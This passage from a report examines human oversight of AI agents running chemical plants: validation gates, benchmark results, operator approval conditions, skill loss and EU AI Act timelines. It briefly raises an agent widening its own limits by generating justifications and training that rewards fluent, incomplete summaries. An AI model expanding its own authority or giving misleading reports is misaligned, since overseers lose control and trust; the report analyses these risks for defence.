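- **Fixed checks and simulation:** it also had to pass gate T4.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes the ADMIT gates, which apply to a written record that the agent submits with each proposed action.

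| Gate | What the record must show |
|---|---|
| T0 | It is complete and its references are valid |
| T1 | Trusted evidence supports the action |
| T2 | The agent has identified the relevant hazard |
| T3 | The agent has the authority to act and has followed the procedure |
| T4 | The plant is predicted to stay within its limits |

A record that fails even one gate is ineligible. Holding, checking further and escalating to a person are all valid actions. In OperAItor, the agent has to cite measurements from a trusted log, and its own diagnosis does not count as evidence.

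OperAItor's version of T4 rejects an action if the plant would cross a protective limit or if the action would reduce the safety margin too much. The margin is 1 at the normal operating point and 0 at the limit, and an action may not reduce it by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. In the example plant, the normal reactor level is 60 percent and the trip is at 90, so the margin is 0.5 at 75 percent and about 0.27 at 82 percent. If the level would peak at 75 percent with no action and at 82 percent with the agent's action, T4 would reject the action because it reduces the margin by about 0.23.

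### What validation added

Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The next table shows the number of stops with each of the four small language models, all well behind the best models of 2026.

| Validation | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
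| Fixed checks (T0–T3) | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed checks and simulation (T0–T4) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The three larger models had between 5 and 8 stops with validation and 7 without it, compared with 18 when there was no agent. Most of the improvement therefore came from having an agent at all. The plant with no agent also had no operator to respond to the faults, and a person who started the standby pumps would probably have prevented several of the 18 stops.

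Validation made the most difference for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. Its 13 stops fell to 7 with fixed checks but rose to 15 with the language-model judge, which had the same weaknesses as the model it was judging.

The fixed checks may have helped more by prompting useful actions than by blocking bad ones. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without the checks. With them, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the record and getting feedback guided the model toward a usable command, but they did not test this separately.

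Validation could do little to help the larger models on this benchmark. Most set-ups failed in the same seven scenarios, four involving a loss of condenser cooling and three a leaking reflux drum. In a separate analysis of the cooling-loss scenarios, no permitted action would have kept the plant within its limits on its own, although a combination might have.

Validation had a clearer effect when the agent could act repeatedly. In another set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes for as long as a fault lasted. The plant stopped 9 times without validation and 11 times with the judge, but only 5 times with either simulation or fixed checks. In one unvalidated run, repeated cuts to the feed and changes to the pressure setpoint upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the plant stopped after the original fault had ended.

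Vyas and Mercangöz also estimate that validated agents using the three larger models recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of a $399,000 loss. About 90 percent of that loss comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so these figures mostly reflect the number of stops.

These results are hard to apply to a real plant because the simulator that checked the actions matched the plant exactly, including its current state, which no real simulator could do. Each combination of model, validation and scenario ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance.

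The plant's clock also paused while the agent made each decision. With simulation, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, per decision. When the reflux pump failed and nobody acted, the plant stopped about seven minutes later. A decision that slow would probably have come too late in a real plant.

### Why an action can pass every documentary check

Gates T0 to T3 check an agent's justification for an action but do not predict what the action will do. In one run without validation, the reflux drum was leaking and the agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. The level controller then drew off more liquid, and the plant stopped at minute 23 instead of minute 46.

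The agent had permission to change that setpoint, and the new value was within range. A record of the change could have cited the true drum level, identified the hazard and included every required step. The record could therefore have passed all four gates, even though the change made the stop happen 23 minutes earlier.

When a simulation chose the action for the same fault, the agent cut the feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The column then needed less reflux, so the drum held enough liquid until the leak ended.

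Gate T4 can catch this kind of mistake, but only if the harm appears within its 30-minute prediction. In the scenario where the feed pump failed, the plant took more than an hour to stop. An action whose harm develops that slowly could pass T4 as well.

### What standing rules did for everyday users

A rule written in advance protects a plant only if it determines whether an action is allowed. In Yan's experiment, described in the section on reviewer fatigue, people who wrote standing rules blocked fewer of an assistant's unwanted actions than people who reviewed each action. Most of the standing rules required the assistant to ask first, which left the decisions for later.

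Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran under the rules, people approved 133 in those later decisions, when the assistant asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. "Allow" and "never" rules covered 46 unwanted actions and stopped 31 (67 percent), while people stopped 33 percent of the unwanted actions that "ask" rules sent to them. This does not prove that firm rules work better, because cautious people may have been more likely to write them.

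Many people chose "ask" even for actions the assistant didn't need to take. None of the tasks required it to read private information, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for that and only 10 chose "never". People didn't know what the assistant would try to do, so keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable.

The experiment had two weaknesses. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the original random assignment, but the gap between that group and the people who approved each action was larger among participants from before the change, at 25.0 percentage points compared with 20.1 overall. The participants also had only four broad categories for their rules, such as "spend money", so one rule had to cover both wanted and unwanted actions.

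Unlike these participants, engineers can set a limit of 80 °C instead of choosing a rule for "temperature changes" in general. They also know the equipment, have more than a few minutes to decide, and have colleagues who review the limits.

But engineers who cannot agree on a limit may also be tempted to choose "ask". They can write "operator to confirm", which sends the decision to the control room, possibly during an upset. The operator may then assume that the engineers have already ruled out anything dangerous. Yan's experiment did not test this, because the same people wrote the rules and answered the requests.

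A plant can check draft limits for this problem by comparing the agent's proposals from the past month against them. If the limits would have sent most of those proposals back to the operator, the engineers have left too much undecided.

### Limits that nobody can fully inspect

People cannot examine every action that broad limits would allow, any more than they can examine every action an agent might take. For example, the four production changes described earlier could each have been within sensible limits, but together they needed more cooling water than the column's valve could supply.

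More documentation does not remove this problem. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that ADMIT's verdicts can be misleading when a plant's profile is missing procedures or contains incorrect constraints. The building managers who worked with Luo and colleagues also struggled to list all their constraints in advance.

The objection holds for broad limits but is much weaker for narrow ones. The limits at the start of this section allow 5 temperatures and 11 reflux flows in whole steps, or 55 combinations. Testing each with three feed rates and three cooling water temperatures takes 495 simulations, few enough for an engineer to look closely at the worst cases. If the agent could change four more setpoints, with 11 values each, testing would take about 7 million simulations.

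Timo Lindfors of Advania, too, recommends starting narrow in industrial networks. Advania's market survey, reported by the Finnish site ETN in November 2026, found that AI still has very little independence in managing these networks. People use it for monitoring, finding problems and planning changes, but they want to make the decisions themselves. Lindfors knew of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval.

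Lindfors expects AI to start with tasks where people can contain any problems, and to get wider limits as it succeeds. Advania sells network services, and ETN gives no sample size or percentages, so the survey is better evidence that there is caution in the industry than of how common it is.

Widening the limits requires evidence, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it may seem. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, after 300 changes without a fault, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below about 1 percent, if the changes are independent. This bound doesn't cover temperatures the agent has never tried, or summer operation if the agent has run only in winter. Engineers should therefore widen one limit at a time, simulate the newly permitted region first, and decide in advance what would make them narrow the limit again.

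Records of refused commands can help engineers choose which limit to widen, because they show which limits the agent keeps reaching. But they also create pressure to widen limits, because a refused command may appear as lost savings, while an accident that the limit prevented does not appear.

The agent should not be able to widen its own limits by generating a justification for doing so. In ADMIT, the agent's authority can shrink during a fault, but a justification in the model's output for a broader action cannot expand it. In a plant, widening a limit should go through management of change, just like setting the original one.

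A rollback plan reduces the damage when the limits turn out to be wrong. Lindfors wants the AI to present one before each change, and he would like plants to automate the reversal where possible. He can imagine a later stage in which monitoring detects the harm and another AI system repairs it.

Rollback is harder in a reactor than in a network. A network switch usually works as before once its saved configuration is restored, but returning the reactor's setpoint to 78 °C does not repair damaged catalyst. The plan should state how to reverse each permitted action, how long the reversal takes and what it cannot recover. Actions with no workable reversal should stay outside the approved limits.

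The reversal also needs limits, because moving several setpoints back at once can upset the plant as much as the original mistake. Some faults can't be fixed by restoring the old setpoints. In OperAItor, for example, doing so would not have brought back the condenser's cooling. A plant's rollback plan therefore also needs a controlled shutdown that works without the agent.

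## When an approval no longer gives control or responsibility

When an operator approves one setpoint or an engineer signs a month of limits, somebody's name goes into a record. The record shows only that someone with the right login pressed "approve". After an accident, the company can still point to that name and argue that the action was under human control because a person approved it.

### What the argument assumes

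To get from the approval to human control, the argument needs five premises about the approver:

1. They had time to judge the action.
2. They had the relevant information.
3. They were competent to judge it.
4. They had evidence that did not come from the agent.
5. They could really have refused.

Any of these can be false while the approval stays valid under the plant's rules.

The time between request and approval is the easiest thing to check. An operator who approves a request four seconds after it appears cannot have looked at the reactor's trends. A long gap is less informative, because the operator may have been reading or out of the room. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law article on people who take part in automated decisions, points out that the human may be in the toilet at the crucial moment.

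Relevant information may exist but not reach the approver. Suppose the laboratory finds an impurity in the morning's feed that makes the reactor run hotter, but the result is stored in a laboratory system that neither the agent nor the operator can see. The agent's request to raise the temperature is accurate, and the operator approves it, but would not have done so if they had known about the impurity.

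An approver may lack the competence to judge a change, for example when someone from the water treatment unit covers for a sick colleague and approves a change to the distillation column. They have the right permissions and years of experience, but none with columns. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experts relied too much on AI when working just outside their own field, such as experienced programmers using a coding agent in an unfamiliar language.

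In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant lacked independent evidence when they took actions that uncovered the reactor core, which partly melted. Crootof and colleagues recount that the instruments showed an open valve as closed and that no instrument measured whether water covered the core. An operator similarly lacks independent evidence when the request, trend and forecast all depend on one faulty sensor, as in the RISE kiln simulation.

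Operators can have the formal power to refuse but find it hard to use. Approving might take one click, while refusing takes a written explanation and a call to the shift supervisor, and the agent sends the same request again ten minutes later. Few operators would do all that at four in the morning over a small doubt.

A strict reading of these conditions would disqualify many ordinary sign-offs. A plant manager who signs a management-of-change form has usually not checked the calculations. The manager relies on engineers who did check them and can explain how, so the conditions apply to those engineers. But when an AI agent proposes a change, it may reach the approver without anyone having checked it. The conditions matter less for small changes that anyone can reverse.

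An approver who meets all five conditions can still be wrong. In that case the mistake is their own, and it is fair to hold them responsible for it.

### Measuring what an approval adds

A more direct test of control is whether the approver would have refused if the request had been bad. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, c the share of bad requests that the operator refuses, and f the share of good requests that the operator refuses. Then:

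share of approved requests that are bad = b(1 − c) / (b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f))

Suppose 1 percent of an agent's requests are bad.

| Operator | Share of approved requests that are bad |
|---|---|
| Refuses 90 percent of bad requests and no good ones | 0.10 percent |
| Refuses 13.6 percent of bad requests, like Anthropic's testers, and no good ones | 0.87 percent |
| Refuses 5 percent of all requests, good or bad | 1.00 percent |

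The third operator's approval adds nothing, even though this operator refuses more requests than either of the others. By itself, the override rate (the share of an agent's proposals that people refuse or change) is therefore a poor measure of control. If ten of 1,000 requests are bad and operators refuse 30, they may have caught all ten, but if they refused at random, there is a 74 percent chance that they caught none.

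Plants need to know which requests were bad, from test cases or from re-examining a sample, before an override rate tells them much.

### When refusing does harm

Refusing a request normally leaves the plant as it was, but refusing partway through a procedure may not. Suppose the example plant is changing products, and the agent stops at a hold point with the reactor half full of a mixture that turns solid after 40 minutes. The agent proposes sending the mixture to the column. The operator suspects that the column isn't ready, but refusing would let the mixture turn solid in the reactor, and clearing it would take a week.

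If the operator approves, the log entry will be the same as for a step they considered sound. The operator did choose, perhaps correctly, but whoever put the hold point there had already removed the safe option.

Engineers can fix this by preparing and testing a third choice in advance, such as draining the mixture to a waste tank. The request should also show what will happen if the operator refuses, and how soon. If there is no acceptable third choice, the operator should decide before the changeover starts, when refusing would only cause a delay.

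### A reviewer judged on output

An operator who is free to refuse a request can also have an incentive to approve it. Suppose the shift's bonus depends on tonnes produced, and the agent submits a request to raise the reactor to 81 °C. Refusing reduces that night's output, which appears in the shift report. Approving may halve the catalyst's life, but the damage will appear months later and won't be attributed to any one shift. A target for answering every request within two minutes could have a similar effect, even with no bonus at stake.

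Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies remove such targets and keep the reviewer's job separate from the jobs of people who benefit from approval. That separation is hard to arrange in a plant. On a night shift, the only person who understands the reactor may be the operator whose bonus depends on it, and a reviewer from another unit would be more independent but less competent.

Changing the bonus is more practical. For example, the plant could ignore production lost while someone investigates a doubtful request when it calculates the bonus. It should not pay operators for refusals, because they could then earn more by refusing harmless requests.

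Monitoring the reviewers has similar problems. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long people spend on reviews and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are higher. But they warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data in performance reviews, and that people can learn to produce good numbers.

### Two approvals that conflict

Plants may buy agents from different suppliers, and each agent may ask a different person for approval. Suppose a utilities agent in the example plant asks the utilities supervisor to approve switching off a cooling water pump to save power. With less water pressure, the column's cooling water valve has to open 1.4 times as far, from 60 to 84 percent, to keep the same flow. A production agent asks the column's operator to approve more feed, which would take the valve from 60 to 72 percent.

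Both requests are accurate, and either change is safe by itself. Together they would require the valve to be about 101 percent open (1.4 × 72), so it reaches its limit and the column pressure starts to rise.

A running total like the one suggested for batches would miss this conflict. Adding the two increases to the starting position gives only 96 percent, but the effects multiply, so software would have to simulate both changes together.

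Tying each approval to the state of the plant helps if one action takes effect before the other starts. If the extra feed were allowed only while the valve was less than 80 percent open, the software would block it once the pump was off. But if both commands go out in the same minute, both pass the check because the valve has not moved yet. The plant therefore needs a shared register of approved changes, so that the software checks each new request against the valve's forecast position of 84 percent instead of the current 60 percent.

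Agents with different aims can also keep undoing each other's work. For example, every hour an energy agent might lower the reflux by 2 percent to save steam, and a quality agent might raise it by 2 percent to improve purity. Each request makes sense given its agent's aim, and the two approvers could sign 48 of them a day without noticing the conflict. Giving each setpoint to one agent and one approver would prevent this, but someone would then have to decide how much steam a gain in purity is worth, which neither approver was doing before.

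In the cooling water case, both approvers judged correctly from what they could see. The responsibility lies with whoever let two agents affect the same column without a check covering both.

### An operator who can no longer run the unit

Competence can also disappear after the plant has checked it. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's worry about lost manual skills to AI agents:

1. Good oversight needs attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the task.
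2. Long use of automation weakens all of these, because people practice them less.
3. The people who oversee agents are also long-term users of them.
4. So, in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer".

Operators can lose practice faster than one would expect from the amount of automation. Suppose the example plant restarts eight times a year and has four crews, so each crew does about two restarts a year. An agent then takes over seven of the eight and hands the remaining one to the operators because something has gone wrong. Each crew now restarts the plant by hand about once every four years, and it is always a difficult restart.

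How much lost skill matters depends on what the plant does when the agent fails. If the plant shuts down automatically without the operator, lost skill reduces production but not necessarily safety. If operators must take over manually, the plant depends on a skill they rarely use. Lost skill also makes it harder to judge the agent's proposals, because an operator who has forgotten how the column normally responds may not notice that a forecast is odd.

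Mitchell and colleagues present evidence from other kinds of work. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that they would miss a fault. In another, programmers became distant from the code that their agents wrote and treated passing tests as proof that it was correct. This is closer to approving setpoints, but plant operators also have written procedures and often simulators. The studies make skill loss in control rooms plausible but do not show how fast it would happen.

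Practice is likely to help people oversee agents where feedback is quick, but an operator who learns months later that an approval damaged the catalyst has little chance to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize as they happen. This difference makes overseeing an agent harder, but it doesn't mean that people can't get better at it with practice.

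Two of the paper's remedies would suit a plant. The first is to have people record their own answer before they see the agent's. An operator might write down 79 °C and then see that the agent proposes 81 °C. This should make operators less likely to accept the agent's figure just because they saw it first. Over several months, the plant could also use these records to see whether operators' own choices were getting worse. Recording an answer takes time, so this remedy suits a few important requests a shift rather than forty an hour.

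The second is regular work without AI. If the example plant runs without the agent for one shift in 14, it loses about 7 percent of the agent's savings. With two shifts a day, that is one shift a week, so four crews taking turns would each run the plant by hand every four weeks. Most of those shifts will be uneventful, so crews would still need a simulator to practice restarts and failures.

Degraded oversight could also make the agent worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions, and a tired reviewer approves requests that are fluent and easy to skim. If approvals count as success, training may favor confident summaries over complete ones. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but have not measured it. A plant can reduce the risk by having its supplier train the agent on what happened to the process afterwards rather than on operators'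 approvals.

### Fewer approvals or better ones

The researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on AI safety priorities put more emphasis on asking people for approval less often. They think people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complex sequences. They recommend requiring human decisions at defined points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is, and relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

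Several AI companies agree that having a person approve every action causes problems. Microsoft told a US government consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Anthropic and Perplexity told the same consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability. All three companies sell or develop AI agents, so they benefit from rules that require fewer approvals, but the fatigue studies found the same problem.

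Anthropic's data on its users suggest that supervision can change form instead of disappearing. Experienced users let the AI agent take more actions without approving each one, but they also interrupted it more often. In a control room, that would resemble an operator who stops approving each setpoint and watches the process instead. This would work only if the operator could see a problem in time to interrupt.

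These positions overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need it. But relaxing approvals as an agent's record improves gives operators less practice at judging it. After the agent has performed well for a year, the case for reducing approvals may be strongest just when operators are least able to take over if it fails. A plant that relaxes approvals should therefore add manual shifts or simulator practice at the same time.

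### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Crootof and colleagues describe this pattern in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found that the automated flight-control software had a design flaw, and that the pilots' training materials did not explain the software adequately because Boeing had misled the regulator about it. The pilots had not approved the software's actions, and blaming them would have been even easier if they had.

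Lawmakers can create the same problem with good intentions. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that an algorithm handles unusual situations badly and that people handle them well, so they require a person in the process without asking whether the combination works. The combination may have the weaknesses of both, because the person slows the machine down but still has no time to think at the machine's speed.

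A rule that an operator must confirm every action an agent takes would be an example of approval that no longer gives control or responsibility. During an upset, the confirmations queue up, which slows the agent and leaves the operator no chance to use their judgment.

Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole system of people and machines, and specifying the person's role in it. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. An operator whose role is to correct errors needs all five conditions. If the role is only to slow the agent down, the plant could use a timer instead.

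An investigation could use the five conditions to look beyond the name on the approval.

| What the approver lacked | Who to ask about it |
|---|---|
| Time | Whoever set the number of requests and the staffing |
| Information | Whoever designed the approval request |
| Competence | Whoever assigned the approver and arranged their training |
| Independent evidence | Whoever chose the sensors and displays |
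| Power to refuse | Whoever set the refusal procedure and the targets |

The approver is still responsible for any problem they could reasonably have caught. For example, an operator cannot blame the display if they had half an hour to review a change, saw a clear warning that it would move an alarm above the reactor's limit, and approved it anyway.

### The case for a named approver

Removing the approver would also remove some benefits. People tend to take more care over work that carries their name. A plant that needs an approver has to keep somebody who understands the unit. And a person can stop something that no rule covers.

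The argument that accountability encourages care is sound when the named person can reduce the risk. An engineer who signs the agent's limits has a week to test them, and being accountable for them is a good reason to use that time. An operator with one minute to decide can respond to the same pressure only by refusing more actions or by approving them and hoping they are safe. Operators who expect blame for faults they could not have seen may also be slower to report them.

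Approval keeps knowledge in the plant only if approvers have to use that knowledge. They use it when they record their own choice before seeing the agent's, but not when they click through forty requests an hour. A company could also mistake a full list of approvers for a skilled workforce and cut training.

Being able to stop something unforeseen is the strongest of the three benefits, but it doesn't depend on approving each action. An operator who smells solvent near the column or hears a pump grinding needs to be able to stop the agent at once, whether or not an approval request is waiting. A plant can give everyone on the shift the authority to stop the agent, and keep named approval for decisions that allow time for thought.

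### What European law requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the people in charge must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse what the system does. Article 26 requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

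Together, the two articles address information, competence and the power to refuse. Neither sets a minimum time for review or requires evidence independent of the AI system. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate systems that combine people and machines.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left Article 14 unchanged but postponed its start:

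| AI system | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that by then only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published and the rest were still in development.

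Systems already in service on the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company that installs an agent in autumn 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether a new version of the agent's model counts as a significant change.

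Many plants fall outside the critical infrastructure category altogether. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, gives three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The AI system is a safety component.
- It helps to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or a public utility that supplies electricity, gas, heating or water.
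- The organization using it is one that the authorities have designated as a critical entity.

Refining, paper and chemicals are not on that list, although the product rules may still cover an AI system in one of those plants.

The hardest question is what counts as a safety component. The draft guidelines include an AI pressure sensor in a water system, but exclude systems that only optimize performance, efficiency or cost. The European Union adopted the amended Act in July 2026, after the consultation on the draft guidelines had closed. The amended Act also excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of optimization or automation, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its purpose. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that this rule can include systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety.

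An agent that adjusts chlorine doses at a waterworks to save chemicals would probably qualify, because a wrong dose could make people ill. An agent that schedules overnight pumping to save electricity might not, if a separate system prevents the reservoir from overflowing. In an example that supports this reading, the draft guidelines exclude a maintenance tool for gas pipelines where the existing safety systems still work independently. A plant with good independent protection may therefore have a weaker legal duty to provide human oversight. That is reasonable for physical accidents but gives no protection against spoiled product or wasted energy.

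The July changes moved machinery, such as a robot cell on a factory floor, out of the AI Act's main requirements and into the EU Machinery Regulation, which was set to replace the machinery directive from 20 January 2027. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including human oversight. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028, so manufacturers may be working under the new regulation without them for about a year and a half.

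Annex 22, the draft European annex on AI described in the section on batch approval, proposes stricter rules for drug manufacturers. The version published for comment in July 2025 would bar generative AI and models that keep learning during use from critical manufacturing applications, even with human approval. If a company tests a permitted model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it would have to keep records of that person's part in the process and, in some cases, have someone review every output.
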